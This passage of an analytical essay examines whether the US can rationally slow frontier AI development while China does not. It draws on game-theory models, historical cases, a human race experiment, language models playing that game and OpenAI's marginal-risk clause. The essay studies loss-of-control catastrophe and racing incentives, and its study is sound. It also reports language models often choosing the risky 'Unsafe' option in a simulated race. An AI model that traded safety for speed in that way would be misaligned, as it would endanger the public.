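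That exception covers much of what worries people who fear loss of control. The disagreement is partly about whether to act before such systems exist. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that waiting is difficult because the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it. Another speaker, Gong Ke, wanted evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, to determine the pace. But he also asked for compulsory reporting of incidents and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

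Others in China doubt that the American appeals are sincere. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicts that no company "will actually slow down", because each wants its competitors to stop while it carries on. Bessent had said much the same about China a week earlier. Each side expects the other to keep going regardless of what it promises, which is how a security dilemma begins. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was milder than the experts. In the words Qi reports, he criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but did not accuse anyone of trying to hold China back.

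A country can refuse to slow down without racing. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from it. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Beijing has been reluctant to accept those chips because it wants to build up its own chip industry, which suggests it does not think a few months will decide everything.

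Chinese leaders have also talked about the danger of losing control. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang said that people could not ignore "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", as The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reports. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, described an intelligence explosion as a possible threat to human survival. China has rules for particular uses of AI but no comprehensive law, though the government confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one.

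Public statements are weak evidence about what a government does in secret, and Rendall and colleagues limit their judgement to how China talks and behaves in public. Chinese companies' release of models that anyone can download is better evidence, because a country hoping for a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to publish its best models. But publishing also suits companies that are behind and want customers, and they could stop if they took the lead.

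Competition for international influence is easier to see. Fortune (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and offered 30 countries a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings. A government can win this kind of influence with models a few months out of date.

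This evidence supports only part of the premise that a rival will build advanced AI whatever we do. China will almost certainly go on developing powerful AI, and American appeals alone won't persuade it to slow down. But Aschenbrenner's argument depends on China trying to reach superintelligence first, and there is much less evidence of that. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if it believes America is racing against it.

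### Six beliefs about Chinese advantages

American officials describe the gap in ways that are hard to reconcile. A podcast from the think tank Brookings played clips of Bessent saying that China was "trailing substantially" and of the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, saying that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". A large lead should make it easier to slow down than a small one, but officials use both as reasons for speed. When Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks cited it as a reason for America to avoid excessive regulation.

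Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. She thinks this is because their fear of China rests more on six beliefs about its other advantages than on measurements of its models. The beliefs concern talent, electricity, data, commercial success, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. She considers each belief either mistaken or irrelevant to the most advanced models.

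China trains many scientists, and some prominent researchers have returned from America, including the head of Moonshot AI. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian adds that Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as the leading American ones and have too few chips to let researchers test new ideas freely.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that it generates less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of the total. The per-person figure is a weak reply, because data centres depend on spare power rather than average generation per person. Her stronger point is that electricity can't replace advanced chips and memory, which China lacks.

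Qian's evidence suggests that China's surveillance system and huge internet companies give it less of a data advantage than many people expect. She points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the content on the web and that Chinese platforms keep their data from one another, so Chinese and American companies begin by training on much the same, mostly Western, text. The later stages of training need specialised data, which raw surveillance records don't provide. China's industry for producing such data is at an early stage. Qian cites an estimate that these later stages will take 55% of the combined computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.

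This analysis may rely too heavily on chips. Observers at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai agreed that the chip shortage was real but found Chinese companies adapting to it, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues. China's cyber lag has also shrunk since 2025, which suggests that the shortage has not stopped it from catching up.

The three beliefs about use have more evidence. Shen reports in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* that executives and investors told the *South China Morning Post* that China was ahead in getting AI applications to ordinary users. According to Tom's Hardware, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to AI models, were Chinese models with open weights. In an earlier period, though, closed models took 96% of the revenue there.

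Some people argue that America is ahead only at the frontier and China is ahead in everything else, so America would lose its one advantage by slowing down. But a lead in everyday use is an ordinary commercial lead, and a country can improve its position by making better use of the models it already has. Qian thinks people who are anxious about losing pick out evidence that confirms their fear. She says they mistake stated ambitions for achievements and a few striking examples for the general picture.

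### The German bomb and the missile gap

People have misjudged rivals before. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938, and the German army started a research programme the next year. Physicists who had fled Hitler feared he would get an atomic bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, thought the only defence would be the ability to retaliate, and early in 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos. By then the German army had given up on a bomb, having decided in 1942 that it would come too late to affect the war. German physicists carried on with small experiments but never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

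Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He asked to leave, and left on Christmas Eve. Hardly any of his colleagues did the same. He later recalled that the most common reason they gave him for staying was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan.

Rotblat's fear was reasonable in 1939, and a scientist who joined the project out of the same fear did not make a moral mistake just because Germany turned out to be far behind. But when the German threat ended, people who had joined because of it found other reasons to continue, some of them serious, and there was no general reconsideration of the project. The case doesn't show that today's fears about China are false. Anyone can test Chinese models, whereas Allied scientists had to guess what Germany had.

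The "missile gap" shows how a forecast can go wrong when it is based on what a rival could do. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviets might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet missile production, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and America was well ahead.

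The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union tried to make up for its weakness by putting missiles in Cuba, and later built a very large force of its own. The forecast of a Soviet build-up was wrong in 1960 but had come true by the end of the decade, partly because of the American response to it. Rendall and colleagues have similar cases in mind when they warn that groups with inside knowledge and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats.

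Governments can also underestimate a rival. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given them the American design. A forecast of Chinese AI based only on China's own chips and researchers could go wrong in the same way, because it would leave out stolen models and distillation.

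DeepSeek's R1 surprised people in January 2025. Its app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and Nvidia's share price fell almost 20%, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Investors had clearly underestimated Chinese developers. Yet by Raschka's method, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, further than Kimi K3 was in 2026. Qian thinks many Americans have overestimated China since R1's release.

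## When is it rational to slow down while a rival does not?

American and Chinese developers are only months apart and most are working fast, but that doesn't show that working fast is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The champions really are playing chess, but it is a bad strategy. She also imagines cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each hoping to get one before its enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city can't learn what is inside the horses by watching its neighbours bring them in.

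The difference matters because people use "we are in a race" to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both justifications hold only if hurrying is the best selfish move, and the fact that many people are hurrying doesn't make it the best move. Whether it is depends on how the outcomes compare when one side hurries, when both do and when neither does.

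### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Game theory studies which choice is best when the result also depends on someone else's choice. In the simplest version, two countries each either race or hold back, and each country scores the four possible outcomes. Only the order of the scores matters. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scoring of the racing view, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4, because it wins a decisive strategic advantage, and the country that held back gets 0.

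This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, a country scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it scores 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is the dominant strategy because it scores higher either way. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A promise to hold back would do little to change this, because a country that believed its rival's promise would gain by breaking its own.

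Making the race more dangerous doesn't by itself make it rational to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a joint race from 2 to 1 to reflect the risk of catastrophe, and racing is still better whatever the rival does. They also lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. This change matters more, because a country whose rival holds back then gains nothing by racing. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. That is true but fragile, because in their table racing still never scores worse than holding back, and it scores better if the rival races.

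A country that races alone still risks losing control of its AI, so if that danger is great enough, racing alone is worse for it than mutual restraint. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that their own assumptions already commit supporters of racing to this conclusion, because a system that could overwhelm a superpower's army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. They therefore describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to race.

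| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Revised scores | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both sides race, while the trust dilemma has a second, in which both hold back. Some AI leaders describe their position in terms that fit the trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

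With the scores in the last column, a country can do better by holding back even if it has little trust in its rival. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back scores 10p on average and racing scores 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if each side could check the other only imperfectly. But the 11% depends on scores they chose for illustration. A country that feared being left behind more, and scored it −10 instead of 0, would need to be about 58% sure that its rival would hold back.

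Racing can be rational despite the shared risk. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control at 10%. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Building is then the better choice. Not building would be better if an agreement cut China's chance to below 10%, or if the United States thought Chinese dominance was sufficiently less bad than losing control. Arthur Compton made a similar judgment when physicists discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said he would rather accept slavery under the Nazis than run that risk.

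### Four "worlds"

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the prize for finishing first tempts them to give up too much. They are more likely to cause a disaster if they know a lot about one another's progress. The model does not allow a disaster to be worse than winning is good, which is an odd limit because AI might kill everyone.

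Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. (Dung is one of them, and two others work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) They use four variables:

- The *capability gap* is how far one state is ahead in computing power, research and wealth.
- The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W.
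- The *cost of losing control*, C, falls on both states and can be greater than 1.
- *Uncertainty*, σ, sets how much a small lead matters. When it is low, a slightly faster state almost always wins.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either pauses, which makes its system completely safe, or races. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

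Two equally advanced states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. If one races while the other pauses, the racer gets a speed boost equal to the safety it gives up divided by the uncertainty σ, 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, which raises its chance of winning to 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%. Putting these chances into their payoff formula gives the following results for three costs of catastrophe.

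| Outcome for one state | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 4, it is better to do whatever the rival does. When C is 10, pausing is better in both cases. Pausing becomes the better choice once C exceeds about 1.6 if the rival pauses, or about 8.9 if it races.

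The second figure is so high because a pause by one state achieves little when the two are tied. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, the other wins 82% of the time with a system just as dangerous as before, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 12%. The state that pauses also cuts its own chance of a safe victory from 42.5% to 18%.

With W at 1, a safe win counts as 1 and a safe loss as 0, so a C of 4 means that the gap between losing and catastrophe is four times the gap between winning and losing. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as extinction should set C close to 0, and then racing makes sense. C should be much higher for someone who thinks it would be a serious but survivable defeat.

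Roussel and colleagues sort the possible situations into four "worlds". In *Preemption*, the only stable outcome is that both states race. In *Trust*, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. In *Safe Harmony*, each state pauses out of self-interest. *Subversion* bears most directly on slowing down alone, because the leading state pauses while the one behind races.

Suppose one state is far enough ahead that it would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. If it pauses while the other races, it still wins about 62% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to under 6%. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, pausing is the leader's best choice even if it knows its rival will race. Above 3.6, the rival pauses as well. A state that is ahead therefore loses less by pausing, and its pause is more useful. The model doesn't measure leads in months, though,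 so it can't show whether the American lead is long enough to make pausing rational.

If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the turning points at a tie also drop, to about 0.8 and 5.9. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, a state that races alone wins only 68% of the time, and the turning points drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so it represents uncertainty about which state will win.

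The strongest assumption is that pausing removes all the danger. If a pause left a 5% risk and slowed development by the same amount, C would have to be about 2.7, instead of 1.6, before neither of two equal states would be tempted to break a joint pause.

They also argue that the world is moving towards a pause because governments and the public increasingly worry about losing control of AI. Most of their evidence is from 2023 to 2025 and consists of open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. Since then the Chinese and US governments have sent mixed signals.

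### When capability runs ahead of safety

States in that model choose once. Real developers can change speed at any time and react to one another, as the two firms do in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, from zero to a maximum speed of one. Safety, which might represent alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, grows at a fixed speed g, below one. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the safety level. While it does, there is a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard can increase as the gap widens.

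A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, which here means keeping capabilities exactly level with safety, their profits grow at only g(α − β). Pacing together gives up (1 − g)(α − β) in growth but avoids the hazard of racing, so it beats racing together when the hazard is at least that large.

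If safety advances at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.3, the condition is a hazard of 0.15 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, that is roughly a 14% chance of disaster each year. When the hazard grows during the race, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make the race worth the same to the firms.

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the possibilities divide into three regions:

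- *Below 0.15*, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing isn't.
- *Between 0.15 and 0.25*, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms would both prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down.
- *Above 0.25*, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of the circumstances is not.

The upper limit is (1 − g)α. A leader that slows down while its rival races gives up growth from its own progress while the rival keeps improving. Slowing is rational only if the hazard it avoids is larger than all the growth it gives up. A firm that is level or behind can't lower the hazard by slowing while the other races, because only the more advanced firm's capability creates the danger.

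Between the two limits, a leader's best move depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a leader that has kept level with safety. If the rival will race forever, slowing until it catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing immediately is worth 0.3448. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a firm interested purely in profit would race immediately. If the rival will pace after catching up, the leader does better by slowing down first. So it can be rational to slow down while a rival is still racing, as long as the leader has good reason to think the rival will stop racing later.

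Matching can also support restraint in this model. If each firm paces for as long as the other does and would race forever after any breach, that threat keeps both pacing whenever pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. This result requires the hazard to stay below the upper limit. Matching here means responding to what a rival does, which is different from speeding up because a rival might.

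A leader whose capability is already far above the safety level may do better to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger. Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5 and the hazard were constant, the lower limit would fall from 0.15 to 0.06, because the firms would then give up little growth to keep level with safety.

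### Hidden progress and distrust

AI companies have models that outsiders haven't seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't observe the capability. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead equal to the delay multiplied by 1 − g, and keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. The longer the delay, the more tempting it is to cheat.

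An agreement can survive much more secrecy when the danger is greater. With the same values of g, α and β, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 0.4, the formula allows a delay of about 0.4 units of time at a hazard of 0.16, just above the minimum. That is five months if the unit is a year. At a hazard of 0.20, it allows about two and a half years. This is a good reason to let outside evaluators see models before release, because their reports shorten the delay.

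In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a simpler race in which stopping is permanent and the danger comes only from developing new technology. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race has a ceiling, beyond which a firm wouldn't continue even if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. The race also has a floor, where a firm without serious competition would stop. With one set of example values, the floor is about 1.9 and the ceiling about 3.5, so competition can carry the technology nearly twice as far.

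The ceiling can disappear if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops may then wait a long time for its rival to notice and follow, losing ground while the danger continues. If the expected wait is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Two rational firms may race until disaster if each suspects that the other is an irrational type that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, this happens in every equilibrium. If it is moderate, racing and stopping immediately are both possible. If it is weak, the firms are unlikely to race forever.

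Partial monitoring of a rival can be worse than none. Two firms may be willing to stop on an agreed date if each knows that it can't quickly check on the other. If news arrives a little faster, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other really stopped, and the agreement collapses. In one example, a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, and a firm can risk stopping first if it takes less than about 0.6. Between those delays, they race until disaster. The example illustrates the possibility, but its particular numbers mean little because it assumes a very high hazard.

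Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where an existing system could still cause a catastrophe after everyone has stopped development. The risk's growth rate then restrains firms, rather than its current level. Firms that already live with a severe risk have "nothing left to lose", in the paper's phrase, because they have less future profit to protect and so lose less from a small increase in risk.

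### One cautious company among three

We can learn little from two-player models about a company with several competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each decide how much computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all, and a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only a third of the danger that speed creates.

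In the baseline, the companies spend half their computing power on this research. They take 18 months to get from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that beats the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The shared rule that works best for the three companies together would stretch this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6%.

If only one company slows to the speed that the common rule would require, its rivals reduce their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. Gan emphasises how much less this is than the common rule achieves, but it is still a large reduction for one company to bring about, if the inputs are right. The company's reason not to slow down is that it bears the commercial cost, while most of the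 benefit goes to its competitors and the public.

The model's weak point is its inputs. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from a measurement. If the starting figure is 25% instead, the common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Gan also assumes that the companies use half their computing power for research, then sets how strongly the prize rewards speed to make that their best choice, so the model can't be evidence that competition is the main cause of their speed. The common rule would nearly halt research, allowing it only 0.06% of computing power. If the rule could delay the companies by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

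Gan finds that the race in the model slows if there is a binding limit on research or if every company publishes its discoveries immediately. Publishing works because no company can then get ahead, but the model leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the discoveries too. Voluntary safety audits, like those in the White House accord, would not slow the companies, because each would still gain just as much from speed.

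### What the models leave out

These models all assume that decision-makers are rational and know the odds. Experiments can test whether people behave this way, but governments aren't single decision-makers. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president also has elections to win, which may favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states also agree about how bad a catastrophe would be, but real leaders don't. A leader who thinks the danger is a hoax is playing a prisoner's dilemma, even if the other side thinks it is in a trust dilemma and is waiting for a sign of restraint. Evidence of danger that convinces both governments could therefore change the game without changing anybody's values. If it convinces only one, that government becomes more willing to pause, but its rival is no less likely to race.

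The models also assume that each side's progress comes only from its own work. In reality, followers learn from the leader's releases and by distilling its models, so a leader that slows down also slows them somewhat. This strengthens the case for slowing alone. Theft weakens the case, because a rival that can steal the leader's latest model may catch up soon after the leader slows.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If alignment researchers need ever stronger models, as supporters of racing argue, slowing down would also slow safety research, and the paper exaggerates the benefit of doing so. But the assumption is reasonable for now if Amodei is right that researchers can still learn plenty from current models.

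Finally, the models include only the racers' interests. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as losses from a disaster, and they point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the rest of society. Slowing down could therefore be right in many cases where it is not in a firm's interest.

### If the risk is small

Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely should not expect to find a case for slowing down in these models. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms facing a low enough hazard are both better off racing, so they have no problem of trust to solve. People who hold this view and people who want to slow down disagree about the size of the danger, which game theory cannot settle.

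With Roussel and colleagues' payoffs, whether pausing is rational depends heavily on how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe. Their safety level determines both this risk and the speed gained by racing, but one can vary them separately. Suppose racing alone from a tie still wins 82% of the time, but the chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe is 1% instead of 15%. Pausing is then the best reply to a rival's pause only if C is at least 38, compared with 1.6 before. It is the best reply to a rival that races only if C is at least about 171.

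Someone who thinks racing is justified must also believe that winning matters a great deal. If the winner's advantage is only 0.2, because rivals can soon catch up, racing alone at a 1% risk raises a state's payoff from 0.90 to at most 0.96. If the winner takes everything, racing alone at the same risk raises the payoff from 0.50 to as much as 0.81. Someone who believes AI is fairly safe and will spread like other technologies has reason to support ordinary commercial competition, but little reason to accept large sacrifices to be first.

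Many people are unsure how large the risk is. A government that thinks 1% and 15% are equally likely should use the average, 8%, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the risk. At 8%, pausing becomes the best reply to a pause once C is about 3.9. That threshold is much closer to the one for someone sure the risk is 15% than to the one for someone sure it is 1%.

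## What does pressure from rivals do to safety in practice?

In formal models of an AI race, each side weighs the danger against the prize. Real people may do something simpler, such as copying their rival's last move. Direct evidence is scarce, and the best of it comes from a game that people played for small sums of money. Companies' safety rules, and the times a company has stopped work, are harder to interpret but closer to the real decisions.

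### An AI race for a £2 prize

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each player acted as a company racing against one anonymous competitor.

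In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward one step. Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and also earned more money in that round, whatever the other player chose. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further then won a prize worth £2, and tied players shared it.

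Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which came at the end of the race and wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices from the second round on. Its last two columns, calculated from the payoff rules, show what each player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length, if both always made the same choice.

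| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | £1.18 | £1.22 |
| 60% | 55.8% | £1.18 | £0.54 |
| 90% | 56.4% | £1.18 | £0.14 |

Two players who were both reckless lost nothing at a maximum risk of 10% and nearly everything at 90%. Yet players at 90% chose Unsafe as often as those at 60%. The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's advance prediction that higher risk would make people more careful. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe more often, but 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in choices was not statistically significant after accounting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

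The rules help explain why even a 90% risk did not deter people more. Against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize, and in a nine-round race it carried only a 10% chance of a setback. People who believe AI could give a decisive strategic advantage similarly expect a small lead to win everything.

The competitor's previous choice mattered more than the level of risk. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the competitor had chosen it in the previous round. Players were also more likely to switch to Safe when the competitor had chosen Safe. Players who began with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later.

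The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, has weaker support. Players who were behind did choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but mainly when both had chosen Safe in the previous round. Even then, the difference was only just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Adding up the coefficients suggests that the pattern reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe. This may be partly because choosing Unsafe put people ahead, so the leaders included many habitual risk-takers. These results about competitors and race position all came from tests that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, and they present them as exploratory.

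The experiment has a more basic limitation as evidence about companies or states, because every player had a rival. It shows how people behave in a race, but without a comparison group of players who had no rivals, we can't tell how much of the risk-taking the race caused.

The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it. A dangerous AI system could harm millions of people who had no part in building it, so a real company has less reason to be careful than these players had. On the other hand, companies and governments have engineers, lawyers and reputations, can talk to their rivals, and have far more than £2 at stake. The players also knew the exact odds, which nobody does in AI. So the experiment makes it more plausible that one developer's carelessness spreads to others, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

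### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play this game against copies of themselves (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

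GPT-5.4-nano looks the most human on this measure, but it played differently. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next move, and the competitor's previous choice supplied 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people here, at 51%, although it was much more cautious than they were on average.

Each language model also played in a narrow range of ways, whereas people varied widely. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven typical patterns. All eleven occurred among people, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. The model almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its choices were more sensible than people's, since players who were both reckless lost nothing in the first case and nearly everything in the second.

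Pham and colleagues gave some models instructions that described their company's executive, on a six-step scale from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most fond of risk raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human players' attitudes to risk, measured before the game, had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the race. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues gave the full test only to Qwen, so it doesn't show how well the other seven models followed the game. Most of those seven were small, cheap models, and the results may not carry over to the strongest ones.

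These results are very limited evidence of how companies or states behave. They matter more as a warning to anyone who might use language models to rehearse a contest with a rival. An analyst would get a cautious rival from one model and a reckless one from another, and could reverse either by changing a sentence in the prompt.

### What companies' own rules allow

The leading AI companies have published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. A company with such rules has to decide in advance what it will do if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

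OpenAI answered this in April 2025, in a section on "marginal risk" in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In each area OpenAI defines a "High" level of capability, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which requires them during development as well. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It may do so only if all of these hold:

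- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It announces the change publicly.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's careless release raises the danger whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. This makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If one company's model will help anyone make a biological weapon, a would-be terrorist can use it when another company's model refuses.

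Relaxing safety rules because a rival has done so makes much less sense for loss of control, because each unsafe system is a new source of danger. If one system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival builds another with an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%, so the second system adds almost as much risk as the first. If applied honestly, OpenAI's first condition should therefore stop it from relaxing its rules here, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

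Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When the company's internal safety group decides whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. This is part of the ordinary review, and the three conditions don't apply to it.

Fortune (2025) reported that the marginal-risk clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The worry is a race to the bottom. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival partly addresses this, since two companies that both kept such a promise could not keep undercutting each other. But a third company that had made no promise could still lead both to lower their safeguards towards its own level.

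The requirement to confirm what a rival has done may be the clause's strongest protection. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in that position can hardly confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are weaker.

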